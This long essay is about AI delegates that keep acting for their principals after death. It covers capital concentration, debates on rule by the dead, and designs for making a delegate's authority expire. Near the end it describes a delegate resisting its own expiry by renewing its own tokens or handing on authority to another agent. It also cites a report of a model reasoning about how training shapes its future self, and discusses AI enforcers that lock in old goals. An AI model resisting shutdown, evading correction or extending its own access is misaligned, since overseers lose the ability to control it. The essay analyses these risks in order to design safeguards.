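The economist Thomas Piketty is well known for arguing that wealth concentrates when returns on capital exceed growth. In a talk transcribed on Amara's *New thoughts on capital in the twenty-first century*, Piketty added that this does not mean "infinite concentration". Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, argue that Piketty was wrong about the past but that advanced AI could make the theory true, and with fewer limits:

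1. Until now, capital has needed workers. A third hammer is not much use to someone with two hands, so when the rich accumulate capital, each new piece earns less and wages rise.
2. If AI and robots can do all the work, extra capital stays useful, and nearly all income eventually goes to the owners of capital.
3. People can then no longer build a fortune from wages. How rich they are depends on what they inherit, how much of it they save and how they invest it.
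4. Heirs have often squandered family fortunes. If AI systems can commit to a policy more reliably than people can, an ancestor could prevent this.
5. An ever larger share of income would go to families and charitable trusts that save the most.

Growth also depends on investment strategy, because a fund that takes too much risk eventually goes broke and one that takes too little falls behind. The Kelly rule, a formula from betting theory, sets the amount of risk that maximises the expected logarithm of wealth. Trammell and Patel note that if everyone saves at the same rate and has the same opportunities, investors who roughly follow this rule will almost certainly own nearly everything in the very long run. A delegate could keep following the rule through a crash that would make a living owner panic and sell.

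They don't expect AI to give investors with equal budgets different returns, because each could buy equally good advice. There seems to be no good public record of what AI managers have earned over long periods, but AI managers can't all beat the market. Investors together own the whole market, so their average return before costs is the market's return. But large funds may keep an advantage. The biggest American university endowments earned unusually high returns from 1980 to 2010, and private firms, which small investors usually can't buy into, now hold 19% of American corporate capital, up from 8% in 2000.

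American foundations generally have to spend at least 5% of their assets each year. Trammell and Patel think this minimum would do little to limit foundations' growth if returns were many times higher. Foundations would indeed keep growing, but their share of total wealth also depends on how much other people spend. If capital earns 20% a year and living owners spend 5% of their wealth, a foundation that also spends 5% keeps the same share, while a small fund that spends nothing multiplies its share by about 70 in a century.

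Trammell and Patel's main remedy is a high, progressive tax on capital. They also favour taxing large inheritances, partly because about half of what people leave is money they would have spent if they had lived as long as they planned. But owners can move capital abroad by making all their new investments there. At returns of 5%, an investor with equal holdings in two countries would take around a decade to build up twice as much in the lower-tax country this way. At returns of 100%, it would take a year. An effective tax would therefore need international agreement.

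### Would returns fall first?

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) argues that Trammell and Patel have described an extreme case. For capital to grow without bound, its return must stay high enough to cover depreciation and to persuade people to keep saving, however much capital already exists. Albrecht estimates that savers want a return of 3% to 5% after depreciation. A shortage of land or energy could push returns below that. Rapid progress also makes equipment obsolete sooner, which raises the cost of owning it. Capital's share of income might therefore rise to 60% or 70% and stop there.

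This is a good objection to the idea that workers' share must fall to zero, but it doesn't rule out a growing share for the dead. A delegate under orders never to spend doesn't need a return of 3% to keep saving. When living owners stop adding to their capital because returns are too low, the delegate will keep adding to its own, and its share will rise even though total capital has almost stopped growing. Lower returns would slow the delegate's growth and reduce its income, but its growth would stop only if returns fell to zero.

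In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that extreme inequality follows from Trammell and Patel's assumptions but finds the assumptions hard to believe. Two of them are that human owners stay in control of AI systems far more capable than themselves and that everyone respects private property at any scale. He adds that AI systems allowed to own property might end up with the capital instead, in which case a dead woman's fund would be no safer than anyone else's.

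### What endless growth would require

For a single fund's share to keep rising indefinitely, several conditions would have to hold together:

- After costs, taxes and payouts, the fund keeps growing faster than everyone else's wealth.
- Other owners don't copy its policy of saving everything.
- Courts keep enforcing the order to reinvest, even when a living beneficiary asks for the money.
- Governments don't tax it heavily, limit its size or seize it.
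- It never suffers a loss from which it can't recover.

One fund is very unlikely to meet all of these conditions for centuries. Growth would also make the fourth condition harder to meet, because a fund that owned a tenth of a country would be an obvious tax target.

If many funds copied the same policy, they would slow one another's growth, but their combined share of wealth could still rise. This could happen even if they earned no more than living owners, because each generation that dies can add new funds. Suppose living owners' wealth and funds for the dead grow at the same rate, each generation leaves 10% of its wealth to such funds, and none of it ever returns to living owners. After four generations, the funds would hold about 34% of all wealth (1 − 0.9^4). Waqfs probably came to hold so much Middle Eastern property in much the same way, because founders kept adding new ones even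 though the old ones spent most of their income.

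## Could an order of AI delegates come to be governed by past humans?

If funds for the dead held a third of a country's wealth, living people would still pass its laws, but they would have to bargain with those funds for much of what they wanted to do. Suppose a town needs strips of land from 200 owners to build a tram line, and 120 of those owners are dead. Their AI delegates hold the land under instructions such as "never let anyone dig up the orchard", so the route chosen by the living town council depends on what dead people wanted.

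In an order of AI delegates, the same thing could happen with leases, loans, water rights and company votes. Past humans would govern such an order to the extent that living people couldn't overrule their instructions.

### Jefferson's nineteen years

In a 1789 letter to James Madison, Thomas Jefferson argued that the earth belongs "in usufruct to the living". Usufruct is the right to use something and keep what it produces without owning it.

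Jefferson began with public debt. He imagined a nation where everyone turned 21 on the same day and died on the same day 34 years later. At 21 they could fairly borrow for 34 years, and at 54 for only one. If they borrowed for longer, people who had never agreed to the loan would have to repay it.

Real generations overlap, so Jefferson looked for the date by which most of the adults who had agreed to a debt would be dead:

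1. He took a table of 23,994 deaths compiled by the French naturalist Buffon, and imagined a society in which that many people were born each year and died at the ages in the table.
2. That society would always have 617,703 members, of whom 348,417 would be over 21.
3. Half of those adults would be dead in 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded to 19 years.

Thomas Jefferson concluded that every debt, law and constitution expires after 19 years, and that enforcing one for longer is "an act of force and not of right". He also applied the principle to land given in perpetuity to churches, hospitals and colleges. The 19-year figure depends on how long people live. If everyone died at 80 and there were equally many people of every age, half the adults alive today would be dead in about 30 years.

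Jefferson argued that a law that expires by itself is easier to get rid of than one that must be repealed. The living may be free to repeal any law they dislike, but he thought factions, bribery and private interests made repeal difficult.

### Does silence count as consent?

In *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson* (1790), Madison replied that nature gave the living only the earth in its natural state. If the dead drained a marsh, those who farm it now owe them something, and can repay them only by following the wishes that came with the improvement. A debt taken on to repel an invasion also benefits people not yet born. Madison's test was that the living should not owe more than they received.

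Madison had practical objections too. If all laws lapsed on a fixed date, so would most property rights. Property would lose value as the date approached, and people would fight over what should replace the old rules. He thought the only solution was tacit assent, the idea that people accept a law if they don't object to it. Without it, everyone who came of age would have to agree expressly to be bound by majority decisions.

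In *The Rights of Man*, Paine answered Edmund Burke, who had relied on the English Parliament's 1688 declaration binding posterity for ever. Paine called "governing beyond the grave" the most ridiculous and insolent of tyrannies. But he accepted that old laws can remain valid, because the living consent to a law by not repealing it. A law that nobody may repeal can't gain consent this way.

Paine's distinction applies well to the tram. Living people have accepted the dead owner's wish if the council can buy the orchard compulsorily and decides not to, but their silence is not evidence of acceptance if none of them has that power. Jefferson's worry applies when the council legally has the power but well-funded delegates fight every attempt to use it. Madison would add that the town may owe the dead woman something for planting the trees, though it is hard to see how that debt could justify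 permanent control over the tram route.

### A vote that never lapses

Lam imagines a country that lets people write a "perpetual vote" into their wills. Each person names a type of candidate, a party or an issue, and the government counts that vote in every future election. If people vote for 60 years on average and the population stays the same size, the dead would have as many votes as the living after 60 years.

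Lam gives several reasons to reject this. The dead don't have to live with the results, they can't learn what has changed since they died, and their votes leave the living with less power over their own institutions. An AI delegate could weaken the objection about ignorance by studying the candidates and voting as it predicted its principal would have, although such predictions are still unreliable. But the principal still wouldn't pay the taxes or fight in the wars that her delegate voted for.

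Lam thinks the same reasons count against letting the dead control wealth, and imagines the extreme case of "Maximal Scrooges", who refuse to part with anything when they die. If enough people did this, no living person would control any property, and the only job left for the living would be to guard it from one another. This is a good argument for some limit on control by the dead, but not against an ordinary bequest to a niece, which gives a living person control of the property.

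### How it could happen without a vote

No legislature is likely to enact the perpetual vote. The dead could gain a similar kind of power through ordinary dealings:

1. Delegates keep acting after their principals die.
2. They keep control of property, or the standing to sign contracts, sue and object to plans.
3. Their number or wealth grows relative to that of the living.
4. Banks, courts and other people's delegates honour their bargains.
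5. Living people therefore have to work around instructions that nobody can revise, in more and more of what they do.

Delegates can keep acting because nobody stops them, and a trust or company could hold the property for them. People might well honour the delegates' bargains too, since a seller who gets paid on time has little reason to check whether the buyer is alive.

The third step is the most doubtful. A single fund is unlikely to keep growing faster than the economy for centuries, but many funds together could hold a large share of wealth. The number of delegates is easier to estimate.

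### Counting the dead

About 8.30 billion people were alive in July 2026, according to Statistics Times' *World population*, and Statistics Times' *World death and birth rate* (2026) gives about 63.6 million deaths for the year. Both figures come from United Nations projections. Suppose that everyone, including babies, has one delegate, and that it stops 21 years after its principal dies. If the number of deaths and the living population stayed constant, the delegates of the dead would eventually number

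63.6 million × 21 ≈ 1.34 billion

or about 14% of all delegates.

The share is higher where the population is older. *All countries*, from the French demographic institute INED, estimates 2026 death rates at 11.4 per 1,000 people in Europe and 7.2 in Asia. At those rates, the dead would have 19% of the delegates in Europe and 13% in Asia. The rest of the world will probably move towards Europe's figure. The UN expects 122.9 million deaths in 2100, and if the annual number rises steadily until then, the global share would reach about 19%.

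If no delegate ever stopped, about 6.9 billion people would have left one behind by 2100. The living population should peak at just under 10.3 billion in 2084, according to Our World in Data's *Peak global population and other key findings* (2024). If annual deaths stayed near their 2100 level after 2100, delegates of the dead would begin to outnumber those of the living in the 2120s.

The long-run share depends on how the time a delegate works after its principal's death compares with the time it worked before. If delegates work for *y* years of a principal's life and *L* years afterwards, and the population is steady, the dead have a share of

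L / (L + y)

For people who have a delegate from age 20 until they die at 80, this gives:

| When the delegate stops | Share acting for the dead |
|---|---|
| 1 year after death | 2% |
| 21 years after death | 26% |
| 60 years after death | 50% |
| 100 years after death | 63% |
| Never | Approaches 100% |

These numbers measure power only loosely. Most of the delegates would have little money, and one rich person could leave a thousand delegates. The number of delegates would matter most where each principal has an equal say, such as in a public consultation that counts objections. If the tram's planners don't check which principals are alive, delegates acting for dead people could outvote the passengers.

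A forecast for Facebook produced a similar date. Öhman and Watson (2018), in *Are the dead taking over Facebook?*, multiplied the number of users of each age in each country by the chance of dying at that age, and added up the results to 2100. They made one estimate in which nobody joined after 2018, and another in which membership grew by 13% a year until everyone had an account:

| | Nobody new joins | Everyone eventually joins |
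|---|---|---|
| Dead users by 2100 | 1.4 billion | 4.9 billion |
| When the dead catch up with the living | In about 50 years | Early in the 22nd century |

Öhman and Watson regard these as the lowest and highest plausible totals. They left out people who had already died and assumed that users die at the same rate as other people in their country. In poorer countries, users probably live longer than non-users there.

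The dead outnumber the living sooner on the shrinking network, even though it has far fewer dead users, because no young people replace the users who die. If young people moved to a newer delegate service, most of the principals on an old one could likewise be dead within a lifetime, while their delegates still held leases and loans. Unlike those delegates, a dead person's profile does nothing, and relatives can ask Facebook to delete it.

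### How instructions could stay the same

Old instructions usually weaken because somebody loses them, misreads them or stops caring about them. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) argues that AI could prevent much of this. It assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human.

**Storage.** A computer can keep several copies of the same data and correct any copy that differs from the majority. If each copy of a digit has an independent 1% chance of damage between checks, a majority of three copies is wrong about 0.03% of the time, and a majority of five about 0.001%. Keeping the copies in different places makes it less likely that one fire or earthquake will destroy them all.

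A written text doesn't cover questions its author never considered, and nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a new technology. An AI system that had talked at length with the people who gave it its goals could apply those goals to new cases, and the system could be stored.

A delegate that has managed the orchard for 40 years may have changed through what it learned, so its operators could reset it. When the tram proposal arrives, they could start a copy of the delegate as it was in the year its principal died, tell the copy only what it needs to know, and ask it to decide.

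The answer might depend on how somebody describes the tram, so the operators could start many copies, give them the facts in different orders, let them discuss the matter and vote, and then adopt the majority's answer. If the copies still disagreed, a cautious operator could choose whatever seemed safest.

Voting removes random errors but not shared ones. If the original delegate misunderstood the woman, every fresh copy will misunderstand her in the same way. These methods would therefore preserve the delegate's first interpretation of her wishes, even if it was wrong. Operators who were very afraid of change could also keep the systems away from any argument that might change the systems' goals. Finnveden and colleagues point out that even an incoherent set of values could last if an institution prevented philosophical progress.

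They claim this is feasible but don't say it is likely. They are confident about storage but less confident that developers can give AI systems the intended goals and keep those goals from shifting. They also think it is possible that almost nobody would build an institution whose goals they couldn't change later.

Their most dramatic claim, that an institution could pursue fixed goals for millions or even trillions of years, also assumes that most of the world's economic and military powers would set up the institution and enable it to defend itself against any challenger. A delegate that manages an orchard has no such protection. Even if its operators could store and reset it perfectly, the council could still bulldoze the orchard.

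### Control without a world government

*Persistent Path-Dependence* (MacAskill 2025), a later essay for the research organisation Forethought, argues that instructions could also become fixed within a single country. Its leaders could train an AI system to enforce a constitution and make every police and military system obey it. Two countries could bind themselves to a treaty in the same way, if each could verify what the other's systems would do. To settle disputes, they could restart the original system. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton in place of the Supreme Court, though Madison himself thought that old laws depend on the assent of the living.

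Permanent rule could come about without anyone planning it at the start. A government might secure its power for 10 years, use that time to secure another 20, and then another 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". An order of delegates could become permanent in a similar way. A town might let delegates of the dead hold land for five years to give executors time to work, then extend the period because tenants and lenders had come to rely on the arrangement.

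MacAskill isn't confident that any of this will happen, but considers it likely enough to matter. The essay is mostly about governments and other powerful groups, so it is less relevant to millions of private delegates with conflicting instructions. A reader of Forethought's summary, *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, asked whether many long-lived systems with different values would compete and evolve instead of settling into a fixed pattern.

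Competition would plausibly favor delegates whose instructions help them last. A delegate ordered to give generously would run out of money, while one ordered to save would still be there a century later. The dead who governed would then be an unrepresentative group, made up of people whose instructions happened to help their delegates survive. MacAskill replies that competition changes little when something is much easier to hold than to take, as may be true of distant star systems. Property law already has a similar effect on Earth, because it lets owners keep land without having to defend it by force.

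### Why the living might stay in charge

The best reason to doubt that the dead will govern is that living people make and enforce the law. A legislature could order delegates of the dead to sell their land, or void their contracts. Living police and land registrars would carry out the order.

But the living wouldn't all be on the same side. The orchard's delegate pays a gardener, a law firm and the company that runs its servers, and all of them would lose money if the council shut the delegate down. American states lifted their limits on perpetual trusts partly because banks and lawyers wanted the business.

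Governments have often taxed or seized property that people had tied up forever, including waqfs and monasteries, and this is some reassurance. But a government may act centuries after the instructions became harmful, or before they did any harm.

Most people may not want such control anyway. Evidence from American trusts suggests that few wealthy families would have sought perpetual ones without the tax advantage. If so, most dead people's delegates would have modest instructions about bills and savings, and would sell the town its strip of land at a fair price. This would make the order much less rigid, but it wouldn't stop delegates from accumulating.

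Lasting instructions can also protect the living. A pensioner relies on promises that a company made decades ago, and a minority may rely on a constitution written by people long dead. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that people might want to make some basic human rights very hard to remove. These examples don't rule out rule by the dead, but they show that living people would sometimes be worse off if every old commitment lapsed, as Madison told Jefferson.

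### If delegates also enforce the rules

The situation is different if the town's police, bailiffs and land registrars are also AI systems, because the outcome then depends on whose orders they follow. If they act for the current government, the council can order a sale and the registry will record it. If their developers instead told them to protect property rights as they stood in 2040 and ignore later changes, the council could still vote for the tram, but the registry would refuse to transfer the land and the police would keep the construction workers out.

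Past rulers needed people to carry out their orders, and those people could refuse. Finnveden and colleagues note that soldiers and security forces have often brought down governments by joining a revolt or standing aside. AI systems that reliably pursued the government's original goals would do neither. If they also greatly outnumbered the population and did all the essential work, strikes and riots wouldn't dislodge them.

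In that situation, making new laws would no longer protect the living, because nobody would carry them out. The living couldn't seize the property of the dead for the same reason. Competition would also change less, since the enforcers would protect whatever each delegate already held.

Weak demand for control would still make it a little less likely that anyone gave the enforcers such instructions. But the few people who controlled the enforcers' design could give those instructions even if nobody else wanted them to. MacAskill thinks some would try, since leaders have so often tried to entrench themselves. Some might even feel obliged to, for fear that a worse government would follow.

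The argument that lasting commitments protect people would still hold, and would matter more. An enforcer that refused to help with torture could stop a future dictator. Finnveden and colleagues suggest making an institution resist every change except those made through a few approved routes, such as democratic voting. Paine could accept this, because the living could still repeal the rules. But somebody would have to specify who may vote. If they let a delegate vote for a principal without checking that she was alive, they would create Lam's perpetual vote and protect it from repeal.

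An order therefore seems fairly safe from permanent rule by the dead if people delegate shopping, investing and negotiation but living officials still command enforcement. Projects such as tram lines could still be frustratingly hard to build.

### Old rulers instead of dead ones

The principals in such an order may live longer. The US Census Bureau's *Global Older Adult Population Projected to Nearly Double by 2060* (2026) reports that people aged 65 and over now outnumber children aged five and under for the first time in recorded history. The United Nations expects them to outnumber everyone under 18 by the late 2070s. If AI speeds up medical research, people might live far longer than these projections assume.

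Longer lives would reduce the share of delegates that act for the dead. If people had delegates for 130 years of life instead of 60, and the delegates stopped 21 years after death, 14% of delegates would act for the dead instead of 26%. But the living principals would be much older and might have held their property for a century.

An old owner is easier to deal with than a dead one because she can still change her mind. If a council wants to run a tram line through an orchard, it can show the plans to the orchard's 120-year-old owner, and she may be persuaded. In a post on Overcoming Bias disagreeing with MacAskill, Robin Hanson similarly argued that immortality alone is far from enough to keep anyone's values stable. However, if the owner had died at a more usual age, an heir might have sold the orchard decades earlier.

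It is unclear how much death has limited the power of rulers. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan's view that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. They also cite an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, which found that the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer if nobody aged. Presumably most dictators lose power for other reasons, some of which AI could remove. MacAskill imagines Stalin in the 1950s training a close imitation of himself and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies, after which it would hardly matter whether the original was alive.

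The more immediate problem may be principals who are alive but can no longer revise their instructions, since they could become common decades before dead principals do. The United Nations expects more than half of all deaths to occur at age 80 or over by the late 2050s, compared with 17% in 1995. Unless medicine gets much better at preventing dementia, many more people will spend their last years with a delegate they can't correct.

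Limits based on human lifespans would also weaken as people lived longer. If everyone lived to 150, half the adults in Jefferson's calculation would still be alive after 64 years, so his 19-year limit would more than triple. Under the rule against perpetuities, a gift that depended on the life of a healthy newborn could take 171 years to vest.

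## How could a delegate's authority be made to expire?

A time limit based on human lifespans grows as people live longer. Requiring the principal to reconfirm the delegate's authority herself avoids this problem. She must be alive and competent each time she does so, and the delegate must stop if she doesn't. If reconfirmation is due every year, the delegate loses its authority within about a year of her death, whether she dies at 60 or at 150.

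At present a delegate keeps going until somebody stops it, but under reconfirmation somebody has to act to keep it going. For this reason, Jefferson preferred laws that expire to laws that must be repealed. A designer has to decide what prompts a review, what the delegate loses at that point, which of its duties continue, who takes over, and who can object.

### What prompts a review

The simplest way to make a delegate's authority expire is to set an end date, as a sunset clause in a company's charter does, because nobody has to prove anything. But the authority also ends on that date if the principal is alive and has forgotten it. Prolonged silence from the principal may reveal a death sooner, but it is weak evidence. A death record is much stronger evidence, but it has no effect until it reaches the bank or the company that runs the delegate. Authority could also end when the principal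 is found to be incapacitated, but somebody has to assess her first, and her family may put that off for years.

These triggers work best together. The date covers deaths that nobody reports, and the others can prompt an earlier review. A bank that receives a death certificate in March has no reason to let the delegate keep trading until a November deadline.

The events that trigger expiry should have different consequences. If the principal misses a deadline or is silent for a long time, the delegate should pause while somebody tries to reach her. After a confirmed death, an executor should wind up the delegate's work. If the principal has lost capacity, control should pass to whoever holds her durable power of attorney, or to a guardian.

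### Suspension before termination

A suspended delegate can't use its powers, but it keeps its records and the principal can restore it at once. Termination ends its authority permanently and may destroy the records too. If the principal missed a renewal deadline because she was in hospital, she might have to pay a late fee after a suspension, while termination could erase years of her instructions.

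Suspending everything would also do harm. Suppose the woman who supports her disabled brother misses her deadline. Her delegate should stop buying shares, but the carer still needs to be paid. A sensible suspension would separate its powers:

| Power | After a missed deadline | After a confirmed death |
|---|---|---|
| Paying the carer and the rent | Continues for 90 days, with no increases | Continues until the executor takes over, within the same 90 days |
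| Investing her savings | Stops | The executor decides |
| Negotiating repairs | Stops, and the contractor gets a notice | The executor decides |
| Deleting records | Stops | The executor or a court decides |

Legislatures would have to authorise the payments after death, because an agent's authority now ends once it has notice that the principal has died.

*WAKE* (2026), an open proposal for what AI agents should do when their owners die, includes a "caretaker mode". If the owner is silent for a long time, the agent tries to reach them, first directly and then through other channels and emergency contacts. Once someone the owner chose confirms the death, the agent pauses discretionary tasks and keeps critical ones going for a grace period. It then archives its memory, reduces it to a structured summary or deletes it, as the owner instructed.

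The proposal seems to pause discretionary tasks too late. The person chosen to confirm the owner's death may take weeks to do so, and the agent could keep trading throughout. A bigger problem is that the proposal adopts the principle "The dead cannot be overruled" and allows no appeal against an owner's wish for total deletion. An executor may still need the agent's records, so deletion should at least wait until the estate has paid its debts.

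### How often to ask

If people must reconfirm their delegates once a year, with 60 days' grace, a dead principal's delegate will keep running for about eight months on average. This is because people die at all points in the cycle, so the next deadline is on average half a year away, and the grace period adds two months. The time ranges from 60 days, for someone who dies just before a deadline, to about 14 months.

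That would leave far fewer delegates acting for the dead than letting delegates run for 21 years. If everyone in the world had a delegate, the share acting for the dead would be about 0.5% instead of 14%.

If 1% of a million living principals miss both the deadline and the grace period, the rule wrongly cuts off 10,000 people. At a death rate of about 1% a year, close to Europe's, roughly another 10,000 principals will have died since the last deadline. About half of those who fail to respond are therefore alive, so a missed deadline alone is very weak grounds for terminating anything.

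A shorter cycle stops dead people's delegates sooner but produces more mistakes. If 1% of living principals miss each deadline, the figures are:

| Cycle and grace period | Average time a delegate runs on | Wrongful stops a year per million living principals |
|---|---|---|
| One year, 60 days | 243 days | 10,000 |
| Three months, 30 days | 76 days | 40,000 |
| One month, 14 days | 29 days | 120,000 |

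The last column counts stops, and one forgetful person could account for several. The true numbers might be higher for the shorter cycles, because a 14-day grace period would stop the delegates of people who were only on a long holiday.

The best cycle depends on the damage an unsupervised delegate can do and the cost of stopping one by mistake. Let *T* be the length of the cycle and *G* the grace period, both in years. A fraction *d* of principals die each year, and a fraction *p* of the living miss each deadline. An unsupervised delegate does *h* dollars of damage a year, and each wrongful stop costs *c* dollars. The expected cost per principal per year is then roughly

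dh(T/2 + G) + pc/T

The first part grows with the length of the cycle and the second shrinks. For a fixed grace period, their sum is lowest when

T = √(2pc / dh)

If *p* and *d* are each 1% and an unsupervised delegate does $10,000 of damage a year, the best cycle is one year when a wrongful termination costs the principal $5,000. It falls to about five weeks when a wrongful suspension costs her only $50. The principal can therefore afford more frequent checks when mistakes are cheaper to reverse.

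High-stakes powers need even shorter cycles. If a delegate could do $1 million of damage a year and a wrongful suspension still cost $50, the formula would give a cycle of less than four days, and asking the principal to approve each large transaction would be simpler. The formula leaves out the nuisance of reconfirming, which is a reason to set fewer deadlines. A reasonable compromise would be a yearly check for paying bills, a monthly one for investing within set limits, and separate approval for selling a house.

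### Proof of life and proof of death

A delegate that reads its principal's email and knows her passwords could click a renewal link for her. She therefore has to reconfirm its authority through something it doesn't control, such as a fingerprint scan on her own phone or a visit to a bank. A video call is less reliable now that a replica can imitate her face and voice.

Proof that a principal is alive doesn't show that they understand what they are renewing. A retired teacher with Alzheimer's disease could press his finger to a phone every month without knowing why. If a delegate has power over a home or a large part of someone's savings, a person should occasionally ask the principal what the delegate does and whether they still want it to do that. The teacher might be able to renew the delegate's authority to pay his carers but not its authority to sell his house.

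A government register of deaths would be more reliable evidence of death than a missed deadline, though it would still contain errors. Suppose the register wrongly lists one living person in 10,000 each year. If about 10,000 of a million principals died in a year, the register would list them correctly along with about 100 who were still alive, so about 99% of the entries would be right. That is accurate enough to justify stopping a delegate from trading, but not to justify giving away someone's property without first giving her a chance to object.

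A register also helps only if a bank can match its entries to customers and checks it regularly. Someone who dies abroad may not appear in it for months. The renewal date covers such gaps, and a relative with a death certificate can act before the register is updated or the renewal date arrives.

### Credentials that stop working

Banks and other online services already have much of the technology needed to make a delegate's authority expire. Instead of giving the delegate her password, the principal can have her bank issue an access token, a digital credential that permits certain actions until a set time. In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) point to OAuth, a widely used family of standards for such tokens, which supports limits on what a token allows and lets the owner revoke it.

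An expiry date on a token doesn't guarantee that the delegate's access will end, because many services also issue a second credential that software can exchange for new tokens. A delegate might therefore renew its own access for years. To prevent this, a service such as a bank would have to refuse to issue new tokens until the principal had reconfirmed the delegate's authority.

Zhang and Xu ask who should decide whether an AI agent may use a person's account. They define a delegation right as an account holder's right to authorise software to use privileges she already has. It has four limits:

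- She can revoke it.
- The agent represents her and doesn't become a new owner of the account.
- The agent can't do anything she couldn't do herself, or anything she hasn't authorised.
- The right concerns how she uses the account, so it doesn't entitle the agent to new data or services.

The agent must also have the principal's continuing authorisation. When she revokes it, the service should cancel the agent's credentials and stop any pending actions. Irreversible transfers, changes to security settings and legally binding submissions should need separate confirmation.

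This definition fits a dead principal badly, because she can no longer revoke anything and the agent has nobody to represent. A natural extension would end the right when she dies and make a missed reconfirmation grounds for suspension. The executor could then grant a new authorisation for the estate's work.

Zhang and Xu worry that a platform may block agents to protect its own business. If it can block them at will, people will invest too little in using agents and developers will invest too little in building them. But if users have an unconditional right to bring any agent, developers may neglect harm to others. Zhang and Xu therefore propose protecting access for agents that meet published safety standards and letting the platform refuse the rest. In simulations of their economic model, this arrangement did better than either extreme in 13 of 14 variants, though they chose the model's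 numbers to illustrate the argument rather than to measure a real market.

A bank that sells its own AI assistant could require customers who use a competitor's to renew its authority with a fingerprint every week. Zhang and Xu suggest independent auditors under public oversight where platforms have this kind of conflict of interest. Those auditors could also set the renewal periods.

### Who takes over and who can object

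After a death, the executor is the obvious person to take charge of the delegate, because a probate court can check her appointment and remove her if she steals. She shouldn't inherit it still running on its old orders. If she wants to use it, she should authorise it afresh, and it should treat the dead woman's instructions as information about the estate. If the will creates a trust for the brother, the trustee can do the same.

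A successor must also be free to refuse. If nobody accepts the role, the delegate should remain suspended until a court appoints an administrator, and terminate once the estate is settled. Any property would then pass under the law that applies when there are no heirs.

Appeals should be easiest for the person with the most to lose. A principal who turns out to be alive should be able to restore her delegate the same day by proving who she is. Relatives who dispute her capacity, or two people who both claim to be her executor, need to go to court. The brother should be able to object if payments to his carer stop, and the contractor should be able to claim under a deal he made with the delegate before learning of her death.

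Zhang and Xu recommend that emergency suspensions have a time limit and logged reasons, and that agents facing a disputed suspension get notice and a chance to appeal. When the agent acts for an estate, a living person should bring that appeal. If a dead woman's delegate could use her money to challenge its own expiry, it could spend years in court while her heirs paid for both sides.

### An inheritance protocol and its abuses

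Hu and Fangting explore a different answer in the Agent Inheritance Protocol, a fictional technical standard dated 20 February 2035. They assume a blockchain on which nobody can switch an agent off, so they try to ensure that it always has a human owner. Hu and Fangting describe this sequence:

1. While alive, the owner names an heir, and can change that choice.
2. When a registry reports the owner's death, the heir gets a limited time to claim the agent.
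3. If the heir doesn't claim it, verified human members of the community vote on a new owner.
4. If too few people vote, the agent passes to a commons that the community governs, much as ownerless property can revert to the state.

Part of this extends ERC-7878, an Ethereum standard that lets people leave digital tokens to an heir after a public notice of death and a waiting period.

Hu and Fangting then attacked their own design, playing both the designers and the attackers in dialogue with large language models. The attackers could report a living owner dead and take her agents, conceal a death and keep collecting an agent's earnings, or present a fake heir. In response, the designers required several independent witnesses with money at stake, time for the supposedly dead owner to prove she was alive, and a delay before any transfer. But each safeguard required another trusted institution,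 and a verified identity became more valuable to fake as it gave its holder more rights. They conclude that the game "does not converge", because each safeguard creates an opportunity for a new abuse.

The exercise identifies weaknesses designers should take seriously, but it doesn't show how often people would exploit them. Inheritance still works reasonably well even though people forge wills. Some of the trouble comes from letting a report of death transfer something valuable. If the report only suspends the delegate, a liar gains little, and the transfer can wait until a court has examined the evidence.

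Regular reconfirmation also makes a death harder to conceal, since the person hiding it would have to impersonate the principal at every deadline. Sham heirs are a more difficult problem, and courts would need to check their identities as carefully as they do when a stranger claims a house. None of this helps with an agent on an open blockchain if its developer ignores the standard, and Hu and Fangting acknowledge that compliance there is voluntary.

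### Would a delegate accept expiry?

A delegate built to carry out its principal's wishes might treat its own expiry as an obstacle to them. AI companies have begun to write rules against this. Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, a draft from September 2026, bars the company's models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning (Bishop 2026, *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*). The code is meant to guide development from 2027 (Revell 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*), so it is evidence of what Microsoft wants from its models, not of how a delegate would behave when its authority ran out. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) already treats a model that people can no longer reliably shut down as a risk to assess.

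*GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, a 2026 report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, gives some reason for caution. Højmark and Newman found that the model occasionally reasoned about how its present actions would affect future versions of itself, though nobody had prompted it to and the test environments didn't mention training. In one pattern, it reasoned that a bad action now might make similar actions more likely later.

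The model appeared to treat the goals it was protecting as the ones its developers intended. But the same reasoning could help a model with bad goals behave well during training and so avoid correction. Højmark and Newman guess that this reasoning developed as the model tried to work out how to earn rewards in training. Their findings concern training, so they don't show that GLM-5.3 would resist shutdown or the end of its authority. Still, a delegate capable of such reasoning might try to keep a dead woman's goals from changing when an executor took over.

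Expiry shouldn't depend on the delegate's cooperation. If the bank checks the renewal date and refuses an expired token, the delegate can't spend from that account, however strongly it is trained to continue. It might still act before the deadline by paying years of bills in advance or authorising another agent to carry on. Limits on advance payments would help with the early bills, though they would also rule out some sensible discounts. Services could prevent the other agent from carrying on by making every permission a delegate grants expire no later than its own.

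### The case against expiry

People often set up a delegate to look after a dependant. If the woman dies and her brother can't deal with a bank, 90 days may not be long enough to find an executor and arrange his care. A court could extend the payments, but somebody would have to apply. She can avoid this by setting up a trust with a human trustee, but that costs money. Strict expiry would therefore be hardest on people who can't afford a lawyer, while rich people would move their instructions into trusts and companies that have no such deadline. A cheap standard trust for dependants would answer much of this objection.

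Long projects raise a similar difficulty. Suppose a man has spent ten years restoring a wood, and his delegate schedules planting and negotiates with neighbours for land. If the delegate's authority ends at his death, the saplings may die before anybody takes over. Letting the delegate arrange watering for a short period would keep them alive, after which his heirs could continue the project or sell the land. The delay might ruin some projects that everyone would have wanted to finish. But if nobody living will take responsibility for the wood, there seems to be little reason for a delegate to keep buying land for it.

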